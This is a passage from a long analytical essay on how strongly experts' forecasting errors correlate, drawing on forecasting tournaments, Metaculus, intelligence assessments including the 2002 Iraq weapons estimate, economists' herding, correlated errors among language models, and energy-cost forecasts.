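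The model estimates how much the experts' evidence overlaps from their forecasts. Well-informed forecasts tend to be further from 50%, and experts with the same evidence tend to give similar answers. This works only if the forecasts contain no noise, as the model assumes. Two experts who have the same evidence but make different careless mistakes would look like experts with different evidence.

### Does adjusting the average help?

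Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their method on 44 superforecasters and 123 events in the tournament's second year. The simple average of the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.132, the average of the probits 0.128 and the adjusted forecast 0.123. A constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.152. The adjusted forecast improved on the simple average by about 7%, but only 23 of the events happened, so a few surprises could have changed the result.

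A later version allows each forecaster to have a different amount of information and each pair a different overlap. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) applied this version to the project's 100 most active forecasters in the same year and compared it with the best of the plain averages. The later version's root mean squared error was about 2% lower for forecasts made 90 to 120 days before the expected outcome, 17% lower at 60 to 90 days and 21% lower at 30 to 60 days. The plain averages stopped improving at about 30 forecasters, while the later version kept improving up to 65, the largest group tested.

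The pattern over time makes sense if forecasters start with similar knowledge and then pick up different news. Months before an election in a distant country, for example, few forecasters know anything the others don't.

However, the adjustment can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to overlap. For example, simple averages of noisy probabilities are drawn towards 50%. Noise can move a probability near 100% much further down than up, so it lowers the average. If two forecasters say 99% and 69%, the simple average is 84%, but averaging on the probit scale gives 92%.

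The other reason is bias. The tournament's ordinary forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and most changes did not happen. Lowering a forecast from 35% to 25% partly corrects this, even if all the forecasters have the same information. Satopää and colleagues (2022) found that this correction mattered most at long horizons, where an adjusted average improved more by reducing bias than by combining information. Closer to the outcome, combining information helped more.

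A successful adjustment is therefore weak evidence that a panel's members have independent knowledge. Applying the size of this tournament's adjustment to a panel whose bias might be in the opposite direction would also be risky. If experts overestimate the chance of an event and put it at 70%, moving their average towards 95% increases the error.

The two models also explain superforecasters' accuracy differently. *Partial Information Framework*, whose model leaves out noise, puts their information at 0.80, compared with 0.47 for people working alone and 0.50 for ordinary team members. The bias-information-noise model puts it at 0.60 and attributes more of their accuracy to consistency. The second account is more plausible because ordinary forecasters are unlikely to use all their information perfectly. When Satopää and colleagues removed noise or bias from their model, it predicted the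 project's data less well, whereas letting information vary between groups made little difference.

The method used to combine superforecasters' forecasts hardly matters. The 2022 paper found no statistically significant differences between a simple average, the adjusted averages and the other methods it tried on superforecasters. It interprets most of their remaining disagreement as noise, which averaging is good at reducing.

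More elaborate methods did improve accuracy for untrained people working alone. Prediction markets, in which forecasters bet on the outcome and the price serves as the forecast, improved it most among the methods that needed no past scores. They reduced bias and noise and captured more information than any of the averages. A trader who knows something others don't has a reason to bet heavily on it, while an average gives that person the same weight as everyone else.

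### What teamwork did to accuracy and dependence

On the same 191 questions, trained people working alone scored 0.19 and trained people in teams scored 0.14. People were assigned at random, so teamwork fairly clearly caused the improvement. Satopää and colleagues suggest that team members made fewer erratic forecasts because their teammates could see them. The project had also warned teams about groupthink and encouraged members to question each other.

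Teamwork probably made forecasters more dependent too. *Partial Information Framework* found a relatively high overlap between the two forecasters from the same team among the five most active. In the 2022 paper, crowds of ten benefited less from noise reduction when more of the ten came from one team. This does not show that ρ rose, since team members also had less noise to begin with.

Working in teams would have been worthwhile even if it had made forecasters' errors much more dependent. If trained people working alone also had a ρ of 0.76, the average of ten would score 0.19 × (1 + 9 × 0.76)/10 = 0.149. A single trained team member scored 0.14. Ten teammates with identical errors, and so an effective number of 1, would therefore have been at least as accurate as the average of ten people working alone.

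This comparison makes the individual team member look better than they would alone, because their forecast already draws on colleagues' arguments. Discussion combines some of the team's opinions before anyone calculates an average. Counting the members' forecasts as separate opinions would therefore count the shared arguments several times.

### Metaculus and recent crowds

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has far more questions than the Good Judgment Project, but its published results on crowd size are harder to use. In Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon found that the site's combined forecast is more accurate on questions with more forecasters, but improves slowly beyond about ten. According to Metaculus, Dillon estimated that doubling the number of forecasters lowers the average Brier score by 0.012.

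That figure cannot be converted into an error correlation. In the equal-correlation model, the gain from doubling a crowd halves each time. With an individual score of 0.20 and ρ = 0.76, going from one forecaster to two would lower the score by 0.024, from five to ten by 0.005, and from 50 to 100 by 0.0005. A constant gain of 0.012 per doubling is far too large for big crowds, probably because Dillon compared different questions. Popular questions may be easier or attract better forecasters, and either would improve the score without any averaging.

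A comment on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis comparing the Metaculus crowd with small groups of its best forecasters, reports a correlation of only −0.08 between the number of forecasters and the Brier score. If so, the number of forecasters explains less than 1% of the variation in scores.

Herding could also reduce the benefit of a larger crowd. A comment on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* reported that users favour multiples of five and, to some extent, the current median, but found little evidence of herding, which did not seem to increase with the number of forecasters. This is reassuring about copying, but it does not measure errors that forecasters share because they have read the same news.

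Recent studies still find that a crowd's accuracy depends more on who is in it than on its size. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared AI models with human forecasters on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models scored better than the human crowd but significantly worse than a group of experts, so the expert group also beat the larger crowd.

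By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test. *The copier line* describes the dispute that followed. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the original project, objected that the human scores came from a single round of forecasts in July 2024. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

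This correlation measures agreement, so it does not show that the model was inaccurate. A forecast copied from a good market will be good, but someone who already has the market price would learn almost nothing from it. The same is true of a forecast from a human expert who looks up the consensus before answering.

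## Intelligence analysts

No published study appears to report an error correlation for working intelligence analysts. Measuring one requires several people to answer the same question separately and someone to record the outcome, and intelligence agencies rarely do either. Usually one analyst drafts an assessment, colleagues and a manager revise it, and the agency issues a single agreed view, often using words such as "likely" instead of numbers. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the US agencies resist scientific measurement of accuracy and prefer critical review. The agencies tried crowdsourced forecasting but never made it part of their routine reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 professionals who knew the projects, and 60% cited bureaucratic politics as an obstacle.

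Published figures allow some indirect estimates of ρ. The most useful, based on five experienced US analysts, is roughly 0.7 for yes-or-no questions about future events, slightly below the figure for untrained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

### Canadian forecasts and shared caution

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and two outside experts judged the outcomes. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall frequency of events.

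Each question had only one forecast, so there are no pairs of errors to correlate. But the forecasts shared a tendency to be too cautious. The best-fitting correction changes a forecast of 75% to 92% and one of 25% to 8%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

This kind of underconfidence makes forecasts too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. These errors cancelled almost exactly, leaving the average forecast within one percentage point of the actual frequency, so subtracting the mean error would not remove the underconfidence. It would still make colleagues' errors correlate, because two analysts who both write 75% when the evidence supports 92% are making the same mistake. Poor calibration made up 0.016 of the Brier score of 0.074. If everyone in the unit was equally cautious, this could contribute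 about 0.2 to ρ.

The pooled figures do not show whether all 15 analysts were underconfident. However, junior and senior analysts did not differ significantly, and *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2018) found underconfidence again in 2,013 forecasts stated in words. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they must defend their judgements to sceptical managers and officials. Consistent with this, analysts were more underconfident on harder and more important questions. Managers also reviewed every forecast, so some of the caution may have come from them.

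### Averaging fifty British analysts

A better way to measure dependence is to give many analysts the same problem. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, did this with 50 UK analysts, who had worked in the job for 14 months on average. Each analyst, working alone, estimated the probability that a detained man in a fictional region belonged to each of four tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. The researchers took the correct answers to be 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, which follow from Bayes' theorem if the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

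Half the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a standard technique in which the analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. ACH did not make them more accurate. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Across both groups, the estimates were about 16 percentage points too high on average. A typical analyst's estimates were off by 23 points, and averaging all fifty analysts' estimates without correction would have left an error of at least 16 points.

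Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all fifty then reduced it to 9. Only the second step says anything about ρ. If squared errors fell in proportion to the square of these averages:

R = (9/15)² = 0.36, so ρ = (50 × 0.36 − 1)/49 = 0.35

This is slightly too high because the analysts differed in accuracy, as the *Time* forecasters did. The published statistics imply that individual analysts' average errors had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Allowing for this gives R = 81/(225 + 81) = 0.26 and ρ = 0.25. Starting from the unadjusted 23 points would instead attribute the benefit of both steps to averaging and give ρ = 0.14.

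Even 0.25 to 0.35 should not be taken as a typical value for analysts, because random answers can produce a higher one. Mandel and colleagues generated random answers and adjusted them in the same way, which gave an average error of 21 points. The average of many such answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which is wrong by 13.5 points. From these figures, the simpler of the two calculations gives ρ = 0.40, even though the answers are independent by construction. On a single problem, any gap between the average answer and the truth looks like shared error, whatever caused it. Testing whether the analysts' errors are correlated would require a series of different problems.

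The analysts' estimates contained information that the random numbers lacked. As the groups grew, the average of the analysts' estimates ranked the four tribes more accurately, but the average of the random numbers did not.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, also found large gains from adjusting and averaging judgements. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes their participants as "mock analysts", so the study is weaker evidence about the profession. It suggests that a shared technique can increase dependence. Averages of judgements made before using ACH were more accurate than averages of those made afterwards, and the difference grew with group size. In the equal-correlation model, this happens if the technique reduces private error but increases common error, which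 raises ρ.

### Intelligence reports and a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports and posted them as questions on a prediction market open only to people in the intelligence agencies. Each report was the consensus of several analysts from different agencies. Because the reports used words instead of numbers, five other experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied, with one to four readers per question. These probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market.

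The reports and the market both overestimated how likely events were. The published calibration figures imply an average probability of about 43% for the reports and 35% for the market, but only 18% of the events happened. These overestimates alone would give the two sets of errors a correlation of about 0.2, if errors are measured from zero rather than from their averages. Some of the overestimation might come from questions that were stricter than the reports, since "widespread violence" in a report could become a question about at least 100 deaths. But the average errors were about the same on 28 questions that kept the reports' looser language.

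This bias differs in direction from the Canadian analysts' caution, which left the average forecast almost exactly right. A correction for shared error that improves one unit's forecasts could therefore make another's worse.

It is less clear that combining many opinions made the market more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, pointed out that the five readers also made their own forecasts before reading the reports. Each reader worked alone, yet their Brier scores averaged 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188. If the market price were a simple average of forecasts from many people like these readers, ρ would have to be about 0.97. But the price isn't a simple average, and the readers may have been better forecasters than the typical trader.

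Mandel also argued that the readers' estimates of what the reports implied mostly reflected their own opinions, because the two correlated at 0.52. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that any two forecasts of the same events tend to agree. They therefore compared each reader's own forecasts with other readers' interpretations of the reports, and found an average correlation of 0.26. The average correlation between readers' forecasts and their own interpretations was 0.43, so personal opinion had some influence on the interpretations but did not determine them.

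The 0.26 is an agreement correlation, but the other published figures allow a rough conversion. The probabilities read from the reports had an average Brier score of 0.252. Subtracting the square of their average overestimate, about 0.06, leaves an error variance of 0.19. The probabilities themselves had a variance of about 0.06 after averaging the readers of each question, and probably nearer 0.09 for individual readers. Assuming that both kinds of forecast varied by similar amounts:

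ρ = 1 − (1 − 0.26) × (0.09/0.19) = 0.65

Using 0.06 instead of 0.09 gives 0.77, so ρ is around 0.7, or nearly 0.8 with the bias left in. At 0.7, five analysts are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. This estimate is the closest available substitute for a direct measurement, but each pair is one person's forecast and another's interpretation of a report, not two people's own forecasts. The correlations for individual pairs of readers ranged from −0.40 to 0.63, and some were based on only 15 questions.

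As in the intensive-care example, the error correlation exceeds the agreement correlation because the outcomes were yes or no. Much of the 0.7 may therefore come from common shock rather than shared misjudgement, but these figures cannot separate the two.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Common shocks cannot explain a shared error about something that already exists. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They published this in a National Intelligence Estimate, which is meant to be their most authoritative joint assessment. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports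 (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). A presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgements (Arms Control Association, *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*).

The main judgements rested on different evidence, and agencies dissented from some of them but not others.

| Judgement | Main evidence | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories | One defector, codenamed Curveball | None |
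| Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production | Satellite images of tanker trucks | None |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Purchases of aluminium tubes | State Department; the Energy Department disputed the purpose of the tubes |
| Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver biological weapons | Drone development and an attempt to buy US mapping software | Air Force |

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) found that the estimate relied mainly on Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer, for its claim about mobile laboratories. That claim helped change an earlier view that Iraq *could* have biological weapons into a firm statement that it did. German intelligence handled Curveball, and the CIA had no access to him. German officials passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January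 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

If Curveball invented the laboratories, all the reports about them were wrong together, so a hundred reports can be weaker evidence than they look to an analyst. Suppose the laboratories initially have a 50% chance of existing, and a report of them is twice as likely if they exist as if they don't. One report raises the probability to 67%. Five independent reports raise it to 97%, but five from a single defector who either saw the laboratories or made them up leave it at 67%. Likewise, a second agency that read Curveball's reports and found them convincing had checked the first agency's reasoning, but not whether Curveball was telling the truth.

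The WMD Commission found that the DIA did not even try to validate Curveball's claims and that analysts resisted information that cast doubt on them. Other sources seemed to support the claims, but the DIA had identified one of them, another defector, as a fabricator in May 2002 and had failed to withdraw that defector's reporting. The evidence on chemical weapons involved a different kind of false corroboration. Analysts saw more activity at suspected sites, but this may have been because US satellites were photographing the sites more often.

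Structured techniques don't necessarily prevent double counting of evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

The dissents show that agencies with the same evidence do not always make the same errors. Every agency knew about the aluminium tubes, but the Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, judged that they were probably not for enriching uranium. It was right about the tubes, though it agreed on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Air Force dissented on drones, a subject it knew well. No agency had comparable independent knowledge of the mobile laboratories, so the lack of dissent about them was little evidence that the judgment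 was correct.

Later pressure on sceptics does not explain the agreement in 2002. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) drew attention to two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball's reliability. One of them had raised doubts while working in Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003, after the invasion. Their removals could have discouraged only later dissent.

The Iraq estimate is strong evidence that one unreliable source can mislead several agencies at once and that repetition can hide this. It cannot provide a typical value of ρ, because investigators chose to study it for how badly it had gone wrong. Shared errors will sometimes occur by chance in any large set of judgements. If ten analysts answered 1,514 questions, the number in the Canadian study, and their errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all ten would err in the same direction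 on about three questions. Estimating ρ would require scoring the agencies' separate judgements on many questions, including those they got right.

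## What makes experts err together, and what reduces it

The error correlations measured so far run from about 0.4 in the Delft panels to 0.9 among econometric models. Applying one of these figures to a different panel requires knowing what raises or lowers it. Broomell and Budescu quote two lists of causes, by Winkler (1981) and Morris (1986). Both include shared data, similar training and similar methods, and Morris adds that experts hear one another's opinions. Broomell and Budescu built a model to compare some of these causes.

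### Shared evidence

In the model, all the experts see the same set of cues, which are pieces of evidence such as medical tests or economic indicators. Each expert takes a weighted average of the cues, with weights that add up to one, and adds random noise. The correlation between two experts' judgements depends on five things: the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unevenly the experts weight them, how similar the two experts' weights are, and how noisy the experts are. If the cues have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation c, then for two experts who are equally noisy and equally uneven:

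agreement correlation = [c + (1−c)A] / {[c + (1−c)B] × (1 + δ)}

A is the sum, over all cues, of the product of the two experts' weights. B is the sum of one expert's squared weights, and δ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the weighted average.

Suppose one expert gives four cues weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another uses the same weights in reverse order. Then A is 0.20 and B is 0.30. With δ = 1/9, their judgements correlate at 0.60 if the cues are uncorrelated and at 0.83 if the cues correlate at 0.5. Identical weights would give 0.90 in both cases, so opposite views about which cues matter most make little difference when the cues are correlated.

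Broomell and Budescu's main result is that, over most of the range they examined, the correlation between cues affects agreement among experts more than the similarity of the experts' weights does, and the difference grows with the number of cues.

Researchers tested the model on 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts who played in fantasy leagues. Each expert judged the value of 40 unnamed players from four or five statistics, and each of the four groups of experts saw a different set of statistics. A few days later the experts judged another 40 players, half of them repeats, which showed how consistent each expert was.

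| Group | Cues | Correlation between cues | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model put the groups in the right order and was never off by more than 0.08. Broomell and Budescu estimated the experts' weights and noise from their judgements in the same experiment, so this accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The correlation between cues alone would not have given the right order, since group 1 had more strongly correlated cues than group 2 but agreed less.

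The experiment also measures agreement rather than error, and the two can differ widely. Suppose each cue has a variance of 1, the cues correlate at 0.5, and the true value is their simple average plus a hidden part unrelated to the cues. The judgments of the two experts with reversed weights still correlate at 0.83. If the hidden part is zero, their errors correlate at −0.26, because each expert overweights the cues that the other underweights. If the hidden part has a variance of 0.3, both experts miss all of it, and the error correlation is 0.69. Shared evidence therefore raises the error correlation mainly through its gaps and errors, as it did when several agencies relied on one defector's account of Iraqi weapons.

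Experts more often share only part of their evidence. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) studies what a decision maker should conclude from such experts. For example, ten doctors might each estimate a treatment's average effect from ten patients, five from a published report they have all read and five of their own. The errors of any two doctors then have a correlation of 0.5, the share of evidence they have in common. The doctors' evidence covers 55 patients in total, but the average of their estimates is only as precise as an estimate from about 18, because it counts each published case ten times.

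### Training, shared models and selection

Experts with the same training tend to interpret evidence in the same way. Batchelor and Dua studied forecasts by 22 economists in Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that publishes US economists' forecasts every month. Armstrong (2001) reports in the handbook chapter *Combining Forecasts* that averaging two of these forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 9.2%, and averaging ten reduced it by 16.4%. Both figures imply a correlation of 0.82 between the economists' errors. Averaging helped more when the economists started from different assumptions, such as Keynesian and monetarist ones. Using different techniques also helped, but less, perhaps because many of the economists used several.

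The Blue Chip newsletter also covers a period in which economists' theories converged. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, compared forecasts of annual growth made 18 months before the end of the forecast year. Between 1977–1993 and 1994–2011, the variance among forecasters fell from 0.83 to 0.25, but the average forecast's typical error rose from 1.13 to 1.27 percentage points, even though growth had become steadier.

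If errors were roughly normal, these figures imply that ρ rose from about 0.7 to 0.9. The typical individual's squared error was about 2.8 in both periods, but less of it was private error that averaging could remove.

Ferderer and Freedman suggest several reasons for the higher error correlation (ρ) in the later period, including greater agreement on theory and computer models that were easier to share. By the early 1990s, one prominent forecasting firm was openly sharing its model and encouraging others to start from the Blue Chip average. Ferderer and Freedman call this evidence largely anecdotal. The rise in the average forecast's error was not statistically significant. The later period also includes the 2008 financial crisis, so common shocks may account for part of the higher ρ.

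The effect of selection into a field is harder to measure, because the people who might have disagreed have often gone into other work. Indirect evidence comes from Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast company earnings. About a third of the users studied in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) were financial analysts, and the rest included students and people from other industries. The paper cites research in which the site's average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's average 58% to 64% of the time. Combining the two improved predictions further, so the wider group knew something Wall Street had missed. But Wall Street analysts may also bias their forecasts to protect business relationships and careers, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

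### Seeing other people's forecasts

Researchers disagree about whether seeing other people's answers improves a crowd's judgement. The introduction to *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* cites some studies in which this may help keep estimates realistic, and others on the risk of herding, where people copy one another and ignore their own knowledge.

In 2015, Da and Huang tested how seeing other people's forecasts affects accuracy on Estimize. For randomly chosen companies, they hid the site's average and everyone else's forecasts from randomly chosen users. They then matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the others. Individual forecasts by people who could see the others were more accurate by about a fifth of a cent per share. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the matched forecasts for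 62 of the 103 earnings announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, whereas a simple sign test gives about 0.02.

In a pilot with 13 companies, Estimize users made a blind forecast and could revise it after seeing the others. The blind average was significantly better than the revised one in ten cases and worse in two. Estimize then began hiding other forecasts from users until they had submitted their own. According to Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd*, the site's average beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users could not see other estimates and 57% when they could.

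In the experiment, forecasts by people who could see the others had a standard deviation 11% lower, and therefore a variance about 21% lower. If the typical individual's total error stays about the same, this would raise a panel's ρ from 0.5 to roughly 0.6 and reduce the effective number of experts in a panel of forty from 2.0 to 1.6. The effect could be larger in a panel where members know one another and some have much higher status. Forecasts by Estimize's most influential users pulled later ones towards them, even though these users were no more accurate than others.

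### Incentives to conform or stand out

Some forecasters stay close to the consensus to protect their reputations, because being wrong along with everyone else reveals little about their own ability. Others have reasons to stand out. Ferderer and Freedman cite a 1999 study by Laster and colleagues in which independent forecasters, who benefit most from publicity, strayed further from the consensus than forecasters employed by banks and manufacturers did. A later study with more recent data did not reproduce this result.

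A prize for the single best forecast also encourages forecasters to differ, since a winner who made the same forecast as everyone else would have to share the credit. Blue Chip's annual accuracy award came with $5,000, but the amount never rose with inflation and the organisers eventually dropped it. The award covered only forecasts made 12 months ahead, so it gave forecasters little reason to stand out at 18 months, where forecasts converged much more than at nine.

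Rewarding people for being different can lower ρ without making the panel any better. Suppose forty experts have an error variance of 1 and ρ = 0.8. If each then tries to stand out by adding independent random noise with a variance of 1 to their forecast, ρ falls to 0.4 and the effective number of experts rises from 1.2 to 2.4. But the error variance of the panel's average rises slightly, from 0.805 to 0.83. Standing out helps only when forecasters do it by giving more weight to information that others lack.

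### Reliance on the same language models

Experts who consult language models may share the models' errors, even if they use models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now several generations old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to 1.2 independent models. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

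Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, citing a 2014 paper. But the untrained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had a ρ of about 0.76 on similar questions, so the models may not be unusually alike.

Common shocks explain only part of the models' correlation. On the questions without suspected leaks, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.100, while the three models averaged 0.234. Shocks therefore made up at most about 43% of the models' squared error, which leaves a correlation of at least 0.6. Missing news may explain part of the rest, since the models received only each question and its background text.

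Errors can be correlated even when the answer already exists and no later shock could have caused them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that language models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would reach 95% by majority vote.

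*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors. In one dataset, a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly known link between them.

Some newer models still forecast differently enough to improve a combined forecast. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best combination of five forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best set included Grok 4, although it ranked third on its own. Excluding it lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points because the two were nearly interchangeable.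 Aitchison and colleagues measured how much the models' forecasts differed, not how their errors correlated, and gave no confidence intervals.

None of these studies measured the error correlation of experts who use the same language model, but the equal-correlation model suggests what could happen. Suppose forty experts have an error variance of 1 and ρ = 0.4, and a language model has the same error variance and the same correlation with each expert. If every expert moves halfway towards the language model's answer, each becomes more accurate, with error variance falling to 0.70. But ρ rises to 0.79, and the panel's average becomes less accurate, with error variance rising from 0.42 to 0.55. If the language model's error variance were only 0.3, the error variance of the panel's average would fall to 0.29, even though ρ would rise to 0.65.

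Model assistance appears to improve individuals' forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which it did so even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. It is less clear whether assistance also makes people's errors more alike. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for this, Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it is weak evidence that people's forecasts remained independent.

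Models may also repeat mistakes that people already make. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community and the models tended to overestimate the same kinds of events, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few for much confidence, but the result is consistent with models learning from the same material that people read. If so, a model's agreement with an expert is weaker confirmation than it seems, even if the expert has never used a model.

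### Choosing people and methods that differ

Recruiting different kinds of people helps only if they bring different evidence or make different mistakes. Armstrong reports that Winkler and Poses sorted intensive-care physicians into four groups by experience, from interns to attending physicians, and averaged the survival forecasts within each group. All four groups judged the same patients in the same unit. Averaging the four groups together lowered the Brier score by 12% compared with one group. This implies an error correlation of about 0.84 between the groups, much of it probably due to common shock.

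Combining forecasts can reduce error more when the methods use different information. Lobo and Nair (1990), whose results Armstrong also summarises, studied earnings forecasts for 96 companies. Combining two sets of analysts' judgements reduced the average percentage error by 0.6%, and combining two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%. Combining a judgement with an extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%.

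In Winkler and Clemen's *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (2004), experts assessed correlations by several methods, and accuracy generally improved much more from adding experts than from adding methods. This seems to conflict with Lobo and Nair's results, but the two studies combined different things. Winkler and Clemen's methods were different ways of questioning the same person, who had the same knowledge and misconceptions each time, while Lobo and Nair combined analysts with statistical procedures that did not depend on the analysts' opinions. Someone assembling a panel should therefore add another expert before questioning the first one again, and consider a statistical forecast before adding another expert of the same kind.

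Broomell and Budescu's model supports similar advice. Adding an expert usually improves the average more than giving everyone another cue, unless the new cue greatly lowers the correlation between cues. They recommend paying particular attention to whether experts use different evidence. A physicist and an economist who have read the same three reports may be less useful together than two economists who have worked with different data.

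### When discussion is worth the dependence

Collecting private estimates first keeps each person's information in their estimate, but it doesn't let experts learn from one another. If the ten doctors exchange their patient records before estimating, each can use all 55 patients. Their errors are identical, so ρ and the effective number are both 1, but the error variance is a third of what it was when they averaged separate estimates. Discussion is worth the extra dependence when it gives people evidence they did not have, as it probably did for the Good Judgment Project's teams. Estimize's users saw mostly other people's numbers, which they could copy without learning why anyone had chosen them.

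Even when discussion is useful, the group does not have to agree on an answer. In a 1974 experiment that Armstrong describes, 96 experienced firefighters in groups of four estimated how likely various situations were. Each group discussed the questions and reached a consensus. The researchers also combined the members' estimates using five mathematical rules, including a simple average, and all five gave more accurate results than the consensus.

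A compromise is to collect private estimates, let the experts exchange evidence and arguments, and then average a second set of private estimates. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested a similar procedure on groups of three language models, which forecast 202 questions separately and then again after seeing each other's forecasts and reasoning. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, this kind of deliberation improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. The survey also reports that giving each model different evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. The organiser of a human panel could do the same by assigning members different material to read before they meet.

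## How expert forecasts of new technologies, including AI, have erred

People forecasting a new technology have few earlier cases to learn from, whereas economists can study past recessions and price rises. A technology forecaster's answers to many questions may therefore all depend on one guess about how quickly the technology will improve. If everyone on a panel makes the same guess and it is wrong, their forecasts will all err in the same direction.

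### Energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitations, and others came from simple models that extended past trends, either over time or with the amount of equipment already installed. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, both experts and models tended to overestimate costs, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges were also too narrow and contained the actual cost much less often than the models' ranges.

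Five of the six medians missing on the same side is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it sounds. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, at least five would miss on the same side 22% of the time. The technologies are also related. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would have lowered several costs at once.

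*Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues) reported a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts, who expected costs to fall by 24–30% by 2030. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reported that costs had already fallen by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind between 2014 and 2019, so a reduction the experts expected to take about 16 years had taken five.

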